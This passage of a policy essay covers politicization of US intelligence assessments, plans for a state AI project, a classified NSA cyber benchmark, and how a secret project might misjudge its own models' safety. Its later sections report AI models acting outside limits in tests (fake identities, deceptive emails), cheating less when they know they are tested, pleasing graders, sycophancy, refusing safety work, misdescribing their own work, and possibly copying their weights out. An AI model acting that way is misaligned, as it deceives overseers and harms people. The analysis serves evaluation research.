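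Gabbard also released earlier intelligence about the security of the vote count. House Intelligence Committee Democrats replied in their *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* that the 2016 assessment had agreed with it. Officials had said in October 2016 that altering the count would be "extremely difficult". Russia could try to influence voters even if it could not easily alter the count, so the earlier intelligence does not show that analysts reversed themselves. The Democrats also wrote that the dossier had played no role in the conclusions. This may be true of how the analysts reached them, but citing the annex still made the evidence look stronger than it was.

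### The Venezuela memorandum

On 15 March 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people whom his administration accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act covers citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so it mattered whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. The National Intelligence Council had studied this in February at the request of White House aide Stephen Miller and concluded that the government probably was not directing it. The New York Times reported the finding on 20 March.

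CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* reports that on 24 March Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment and produce a new one by the end of the week reflecting "basic common sense". Kent argued that flooding the United States with migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang. His argument concerned what should count as hostile and did not contradict the council's finding. In a 3 April email that Savage, Barnes and Haberman quoted in The New York Times, he asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

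Officials often ask analysts to revisit a judgment, and CSIS suggests a more innocent explanation, that Kent may have wanted them to consider new interviews with detained migrants. The FBI believed that some Venezuelan officials were using gang members to destabilize other countries. But the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S., FBI warned* (2025) describes an FBI memo that already took this position in January 2025, before the council's first assessment. The FBI's dissent in the final version cited reporting only up to February 2024. The other agencies knew about the FBI's interviews and distrusted them because detained migrants had an incentive to incriminate the Venezuelan government. Later interviews might have added something, but Kent does not mention any in his published words.

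The analysts kept their conclusion in the final memorandum, *SOCM 2025-11374* (2025), dated 7 April. They argued that the gang's small cells and decentralized structure made it "highly unlikely" that it was coordinating large-scale migrant smuggling. They included the FBI's dissent, explained how they had weighed the sources and listed evidence that would change their minds.

In May, after the memorandum became public, Gabbard removed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, say the chairman was removed for refusing to rethink the assessment. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Feinberg, a former FBI official, are both critics of the administration. Gabbard's office accused the two council leaders of politicizing intelligence and dismissed the Times's account of the emails as "false and fabricated". Emily Harding,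 who wrote the CSIS analysis, found the accusation against the two leaders "extremely difficult to believe".

### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

On 21 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's initial assessment, leaked within days, was that the attack had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

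Associated Press' *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* (2025) attributes the news of DIA chief General Kruse's dismissal to a White House official and two people familiar with the decision. The Pentagon declined to say whether Kruse was forced out, or why, according to ABC News' *DIA chief who oversaw initial Iran bombing assessment steps down* (2025). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, responded to the firing by accusing the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test" (*Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the Firing of Gen*, 2025).

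He may well be right, but this is an inference from the order of events. Hegseth could have blamed Kruse for the leak, for instance, or lost confidence in him over something else. The accuracy of the assessment doesn't settle why Kruse was dismissed either, because a first estimate of bomb damage could easily be wrong and Hegseth could still have dismissed him for delivering it.

### The same tests for both parties

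The table applies the tests from the earlier disputes to all three cases, and adds what happened to the people who disagreed.

| Test | Russia, 2016 | Venezuela, 2025 | Iran strikes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the president taken a public position? | Partly: his government had blamed Russia for interfering | Yes, by invoking the act | Yes, by declaring the sites "obliterated" |
| Did the main judgment change without new evidence? | No sign of it | No, despite the request | No sign of it |
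| Did welcome claims get easier scrutiny than unwelcome ones? | Yes: the dossier got in despite failing basic standards | Apparently: Kent asked for a rethink after the finding embarrassed the president | Unknown |
| What happened to those who disagreed with superiors? | The NSA recorded lower confidence | The council's two leaders lost their posts | The director lost his post |

Brennan's decision on the dossier fits the definition of overt politicization if he meant to strengthen a conclusion that he or the White House favoured. The reviewers thought the dossier's consistency with existing theories swayed him, which could also describe an honest mistake. Unlike Kent's April email, none of the 2016 emails they quote links the wording to a president's political interests.

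The Russia assessment was arguably the more compromised document, because superiors put weak material into it, whereas the Venezuela analysts published what they believed. But the pressure in 2025 was harsher. Although it didn't change the Venezuela memorandum, it could still do harm, because analysts working on the next difficult question would know what had happened to the council's leaders.

### Clearances, staff cuts and a quarrel between agencies

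On 19 August 2025, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, describes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* learning the news from a friend who had seen Gabbard's post on X. The post accused the group of politicizing intelligence or mishandling information, among other things, but the writer could not tell which rules they had supposedly broken.

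Brennan faces the more serious threat of prosecution. In September 2026 a Florida grand jury subpoenaed him to testify in an investigation of whether former officials conspired against Trump, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). Deese (2026) reports in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* that Brennan's lawyers expected charges in two separate investigations.

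Gabbard resigned in June 2026, citing her husband's illness. Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) quotes a source who said that those leaving had no tasks or outdated ones. Curlee and Feinberg say Pulte removed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council alone, nearly emptying it. On 28 July Pulte announced a 30% cut to the office's staff (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). The Senate then confirmed Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator, as the permanent director (DiMolfetta, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*, 2026).

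Some of these cuts may have had ordinary reasons. Even Curlee and Feinberg think the office had improved analysis only modestly. But the council was where agencies had to read one another's evidence and record their disagreements, and losing its staff makes that harder.

The CIA had already withdrawn from much of the council's work. The Daily Herald's *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, a Reuters story from June 2026, traces the quarrel to a task force Gabbard set up. CIA officials thought the task force was bypassing the rules for sharing and declassifying secrets, and Gabbard's officials said the CIA was blocking the task force's access. The CIA stopped contributing regularly to the council's assessments of Iran, a country the United States had been at war with since February. The agency could still reach the president through his daily brief. Gabbard's office said it worked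 with the CIA every day.

Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported in November that the CIA had begun co-authoring some of the council's papers again. They also found that Congress had briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. These disruptions are the best-documented effect on later analysis, but they come from a feud over access and do not show that anyone changed a judgment to please Trump.

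### What analysts wrote afterwards

At least one unwelcome warning reached the president before the war with Iran. Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Gabbard presented an assessment warning that if the United States killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a more extreme government could take power and pursue nuclear weapons faster. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that the president's decisions were at fault throughout the conflict, not the agencies' analysis.

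Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the dismissals are nevertheless teaching analysts to keep quiet, and that silence has become their "only job security". This is plausible, and the Vietnam and Iraq cases support it, but nobody has published a draft that an analyst softened for this reason after 2025.

The warning about Khamenei is weaker evidence against her than it looks. Suppose analysts privately and correctly judge that 60 of 100 military strikes succeeded and 40 failed. If fear leads them to report half of the failures as successes, leaders will receive 80 reports of success, a quarter of them false, and 20 reports of failure, all of them true. An observer who saw only the reports of failure would conclude that analysts were still speaking freely.

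Researchers could look for such a pattern by checking whether welcome judgments have become less accurate than unwelcome ones since May 2025, or by comparing successive drafts. Most of the documents they would need are secret. The CIA's review of the Russia assessment, for example, had a declassification date of 31 December 2050 on its cover page before Ratcliffe released it.

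## Plans for a state AI project and the first classified AI tests, 2024 to 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a secret test of how well private companies' AI models can hack into computers, and gave the main decision to the director of the NSA. Since 2024, some people have expected or wanted the government to build the most advanced AI itself, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The government has not announced such a project, though a commission has recommended one to Congress.

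### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a state AI project. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than people.

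He thought the government might work with AI companies as it does with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them, so the military would not necessarily employ the researchers. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave.

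The risk of theft was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, produced by expensive training, so a spy who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thought private companies probably could not keep China's intelligence services out, and that the need for security was almost enough on its own to require a government project. Without better security, he expected China to get superintelligence about as soon as the United States did, and he believed a lead of a few months could decide a war.

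He also objected to letting a chief executive control what would be the world's most powerful weapon. He argued that courts, laws and military custom had long restrained the armed forces, whereas AI companies' special governance structures had "collapsed the first time they were tested".

His remaining argument was that competing companies might all rush, and at least one would probably neglect safety. A single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. Suppose five companies each have an independent 90% chance of taking proper care. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, whereas a merged project as careful as a typical company has a 90% chance. But if the merged project is careless, its staff have no American competitor to compare it with or leave for. Merging the companies would also not slow China, so the project's leaders might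 still feel they had to rush.

Aschenbrenner admitted he was "not confident" that a government project would be competent, only that companies would be worse. In his example of a decision its leaders would face, a model's safety tests look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The leaders would depend on two secret assessments at once. He noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

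### The commission's recommendation

According to The Washington Times (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, and made this its top recommendation. MeriTalk reports that the commission made 32 recommendations in all and described AGI as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

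A passage reproduced in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) calls for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission was asking for money and speed, and did not propose to merge the companies or make their research secret. Its proposal was therefore less like Aschenbrenner's forecast than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

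### Sabotage, and the Apollo alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, argued against such proposals. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, quotes their central objection, that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They thought a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would act first. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect others to sabotage its effort.

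Aschenbrenner had also expected sabotage, or even an outright attack on data centres, but concluded that the United States needed better defences. So the disagreement is mostly about whether those defences could work in time, and whether building them would alarm China. A secret, heavily guarded project could easily look like the bid for dominance that China feared. But China might have as much reason to sabotage a private company close to superintelligence, so the objection applies more to the race than to government ownership.

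Chessen and Martell (2025), in the Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed modelling an AGI project on the Apollo moon programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and produced technology with many other uses. They thought AGI would be useful in so many fields that the country that spread it most widely would gain more than the one that invented it. They calculated that both projects cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion today.

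They also doubted that secrecy would work, because knowledge of the main methods had been spreading around the world since 2017. And they feared that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. Nuclear power had lost public trust, they wrote, despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. (The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl must have contributed too.)

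An Apollo-style programme would still need secrecy. Chessen and Martell wanted to protect the most expensive models from theft and test them for national security threats. They said less about who would be allowed to see the results.

### What the government builds and runs today

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a national AI project. Trump established it by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). It involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. AIP, a physics organization, reports that the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, partly by training AI models on the government's scientific data. National security is one of its three areas of work.

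So far Genesis does not resemble the project Aschenbrenner described. FedScoop reports that its first funding for a science cloud and new models was $320 million. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, some of it as access to their own AI models. The department and the company Arcee have also unveiled Genesis-Science-1, the department's first open-weight model for scientific research, which anyone can download and modify.

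The government mostly runs models built by companies on its secret networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to use their products on its classified networks. The NSA has been experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a later version during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, which suggests how much the agency relies on outside developers.

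In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes as a task force that coordinates federal efforts, not a laboratory. A secret programme could exist, but one that needed the largest data centres and many of the best-known researchers would be hard to hide.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

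*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score different models. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials also use it to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

Under the order, the NSA's director must make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording could mean choosing the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how its model did.

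The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. Several news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release, which could come considerably later than the release to partners.

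An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump called off the signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcoming the shorter period because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

This part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model, but the government has other ways to stop a release. In June it used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market and then worked with the company on their security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model would probably take this into account.

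### Testing what a model can do

The benchmark tests whether a model could be a powerful tool for hackers, not whether it will stay within the limits its users set. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, but it had not expected them to leave the test environment for real targets. A benchmark that scored only hacking skill could give the same result to a model that did this and one that did not.

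The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, including aligning models with human values, to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks. A related presidential memorandum of 5 June requires AI systems adopted for national security to be reliable and controllable, but the order's benchmark does not test this.

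Under Executive Order 14409, the government assesses how dangerous models it did not build would be in the wrong hands, so this is not an example of a government judging whether its own AI is safe. The NSA still has an interest in the result, because an agency that finds a model useful may be reluctant to see it restricted. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", and the agency has already used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced any assessment.

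### What became public after August

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework, the procedures for participating companies, had been ready by the deadline. The administration did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

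Officials went through the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies the next day, and some of it leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials wanted models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

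The framework leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw one after its release. The same day officials told companies about this exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). In late August, Kosiba said that the NSA was talking to developers but did not say whether any had submitted an unreleased model.

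The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to the Miami Herald. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In a letter, Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

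### How much has to be secret

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the rules were both secret and voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take over. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

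Hickok (2026) makes the most detailed case about oversight in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Outside researchers therefore cannot find out how officials chose the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists adds that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes if the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and it proposes outside assessors.

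Hickok also gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark: foreign hackers could study it to learn which attacks the government can detect. There are other good reasons. If the tasks include unfixed flaws, publishing them would help criminals. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to do well or badly on them, making its score a poor measure of its real ability.

These arguments are strongest for the tasks themselves. They are weaker for the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Publishing a precise threshold, however, might help a developer stay just below it. The security case is weakest for the framework's ordinary procedures, such as who reviews a model, how a company can dispute a decision and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Officials could publish these procedures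 while keeping the tasks secret.

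## Which of these failures would recur when a secret AI project judges its own models

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA tests models that companies have built. A classified AI project would build its own models and have to decide whether each was safe to train further, use inside the project, or connect to other government networks. The people assessing safety would work for the leaders who wanted the model. Most of the causes of the intelligence failures could also arise in such a project, though some would be much easier to prevent than others.

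### Evidence split between teams

Before September 11, several agencies with different rules each held part of the information about two of the hijackers. An AI project would be a single organization, and probably much smaller, but its evidence could still be split among teams. The staff who trained a model would know which behaviour they had rewarded, the testers would know how the finished model scored, and the people supervising its daily use would have logs of what it did.

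Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under direct US government control and expects its technical teams to be the first to know about a danger. She points out that a model could do serious harm before its release, for instance by copying its weights to outside computers during training. Testing only the finished model would reveal such a danger too late.

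Teams can miss one another's evidence even without secrecy rules. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, but together they probably caused the problem. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the pre-launch tests did not yet include their work.

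A secret project would add formal barriers to these ordinary ones. Since fear of theft is a main reason for such a project, its leaders would probably guard the training methods almost as closely as the weights. But testers need to know how a model was trained. If they learn that it was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings from users, they have an obvious reason to check for flattery. Without that knowledge, they are like the Oak Ridge staff, who could not ask about neutrons because they did not know that neutrons mattered.

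The project's leaders could avoid most of this by letting everyone who works on a model discuss it freely, as the scientists did at Los Alamos, but a spy like Klaus Fuchs could then steal more. This failure is therefore likely in a project that copies the intelligence agencies' access rules, and less likely in one that copies those of Los Alamos.

### Tests that find nothing

In 1973 Israel's defence minister took the silence of a secret listening system as a sign that war was not coming, but the system had been off for most of that week. A safety test that finds no problem can mislead leaders in the same way if it could not have detected one.

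In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Safe models pass a test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones pass, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%. If unsafe models also passed 95% of the time, the test would be as useless as a listening system that was switched off, and the risk after a pass would still be 10%.

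Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training can teach models to favour what they expect a grader to reward over what their developers want. A good score may therefore not distinguish a safe model from one that is good at pleasing graders.

Some models also behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, reports a small experiment on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice called the work very tentative, and also described nearly making the mistake of blaming an automated grader that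 had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs on another set of tests as cheating. The grader at first seemed to be at fault because the model had described its solutions inaccurately.

But tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its understanding of the test's purpose did matter. Stating the true purpose and stating a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

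So leaders can't correct for the problem by assuming that every result is too optimistic. The problem is already known, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of tests as part of the limits of fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

An AI project does have one large advantage over Israeli intelligence, which could not realistically test whether its listening system would give two days' notice of a war. The project's researchers can train a model to have a particular fault and see whether testers who don't know about the fault can find it. This gives them an estimate of how often an unsafe model would pass, at least for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

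### One result counted several times

The leaders of an AI project could mistake one source for several, as analysts of Iraq's weapons did. They might receive a reassuring test score, audit and monitoring summary without learning that the same automated grader had produced all three.

Suppose a model in the invented example passes two tests. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model has only a 4% chance of passing both, and the risk that this model is unsafe falls to about 0.5%. If the second test has exactly the same blind spots as the first, every model that passed the first will pass again, and the risk is still 2.3%. Leaders who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost five.

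Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update. One change rewarded the model during training for users' thumbs-up ratings. Before the launch, OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who liked it, and judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too agreeable, even though the result looked like separate evidence that the update was good.

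This ought to be the easiest failure to prevent. The CIA concealed where its reports came from partly because exposing a source could get someone killed. A project would have good reasons to hide some test questions, such as those that use unfixed software flaws. But it could still tell leaders which grader, scenarios and model version produced each result.

### Caveats lost on the way up

An accurate result can also become misleading when someone summarizes it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, but adds that two of the models frequently refused to engage with safety-related work. A hurried official could shorten this to "the models do not sabotage safety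 research". That summary omits the word "confirmed", which allows for ambiguous cases, and the refusals, which could hold up safety research even if nobody would call them sabotage.

Summaries also tend to omit the number of tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. It has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure, but over a million tasks it would fail about 1,000 times. "No failures in 300 tests" describes the evidence well, but if a summary shortens it to "no failures", a minister could conclude that the model never fails.

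An AI project would again have an easier job here than the analysts of 2002, who had to convey doubt in phrases such as "we judge". Testers can report the number of trials and an error rate for many of their results. But someone still has to turn those numbers into a yes or no for whoever decides whether to use the model.

### Leaders who have committed to a date

If Rovner is right that leaders press analysts mainly to win public support, analysts in a secret project might face less pressure, because its leaders would have no public to persuade. Those leaders would still have made promises to the president and to the few members of Congress who controlled the project's funding. They might also believe, correctly or not, that China was a few months behind.

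In 2002 the welcome answer was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and supporting it required at least some evidence. Leaders of an AI project would instead want to hear that the tests had found nothing wrong, and they can get that answer by allowing less time for testing, without anyone inventing or exaggerating anything.

Suppose, in the invented example, a deadline raises the share of unsafe models that pass from 20% to 70%. Out of 1,000 models, 925 now pass, and 70 of those are unsafe. A pass now lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to only about 7.6%, while leaders who trust the original test still believe the chance is 2.3%. They would have trouble noticing the change from the results alone, because the pass rate rises only from 87.5% to 92.5% and a real project would test far fewer than 1,000 models.

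OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update shows how this could happen without a threat or an order. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update because the fixed tests and the trial with users had gone well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". The testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. Testers on a project with a deadline would find that argument even harder to win, and might reasonably decide not to make it.

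### Repeating the test, and marking one's own work

An AI project can run the same model on the same task thousands of times, change one detail and run it again, whereas no intelligence service could rerun Egypt's decision to go to war and count how often it attacked. The project can also repair a fault and check the repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example from outside government. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version of the OpenAI model rarely refused requests in a test of biological misuse, although versions with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio, an outside tester, told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. This happened within the 22 days between SecureBio's first access and the public release.

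Rerunning a test can also weaken it. Suppose a team reruns each failed test up to four times and stops at the first pass, because it thinks the failures were probably glitches. If the runs are independent, an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 20% to about 67%, almost as high as in the deadline example, even though nobody has falsified a result. Leaders could guard against this by asking for the results of every run, but they would have to suspect that there had been more than one.

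A project can also keep training a model until it passes a test. This may remove the fault, or it may only teach the model to pass that test. A pass after retraining is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been, because the developers knew what they had to fix.

The project would also be judging something it had made. The analysts who studied Iraq had no part in building its weapons programmes, so they could have reported a weak programme without criticizing their own work. But they did have a stake in what they had already written, and CIA managers spent months resisting the withdrawal of Curveball's reports. Engineers in an AI project would have that stake in the model itself, perhaps after years of work and many billions of dollars. Companies have the same conflict of interest. This is one reason OpenAI has let an outside group examine how well its internal tests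 capture deception and other faults, in a six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Why the atmosphere was an easier problem

The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere also had a stake in the answer, and they got it right. But their question was much easier. They could compare energy gains with losses, using the most dangerous plausible value wherever they lacked a measurement, and reach a bound without knowing exactly how nitrogen behaves.

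Nobody has a bound like that for a model. Developers can measure how a model behaves on the tasks they try, but they have no accepted theory to calculate the worst it could do on other tasks. One section of *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that there is little scientific consensus even on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

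Pessimistic assumptions don't help much either. If assessors assume that a capable model will look for a chance to escape human control, nearly every capable model will seem too dangerous to use, and if they assume it won't, most will seem fine. The physicists could settle their question by assuming the worst case, but here the choice of assumption largely decides the answer. People may not even agree on which assumption is cautious. Ord mentions discussions in which AI developers thought it "conservative" to expect slow progress, while safety researchers thought the same of expecting fast progress.

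Experts also disagree about which safety work is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only an estimated 53% of the time. This rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments held with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work.

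For the final benchmark, they kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Agreement on these was an estimated 77%, and presumably lower on the closer pairs they left out. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing. This matters because a project in a hurry may want AI models to do much of its safety research.

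These researchers were judging proposals, not the safety of a particular model, so the figures don't measure how often a safety assessment would be wrong. They do suggest that a leader who asked two good experts could easily get two different answers. AI models that are good at other work may not help much. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on the proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A project could therefore get much faster at making models powerful while its judgment of their safety improved slowly.

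Physicists also had to ask whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere only a few times, before the first test and again for much larger bombs. An AI project would have to assess the risk of catastrophe for every new model. If each of 50 models carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%.

AI researchers have one advantage in that they can study small and weak models first, whereas nobody could test on a small scale whether a fire in the atmosphere would go out. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this gradual approach may fail when it matters most, since people might be unable to recover from losing control of a model more capable than they are.

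### The case that secrecy would help

Secrecy can also make people more candid. A company's engineer who writes a worrying report has to consider how it would look in a newspaper or lawsuit and how it would affect the share price. In a classified project, the same engineer could write plainly for a small number of readers. The Iraq estimate offers some support for this, because the public version left out many of the secret version's caveats. A project that had to publish its safety assessments might leave such caveats out of all of them.

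Publicity does not always have this effect. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models misbehaving in tests, such as by fabricating information. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company doubted the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That was an awkward admission for a company racing its competitors. But outsiders can't tell what a company has chosen not to disclose.

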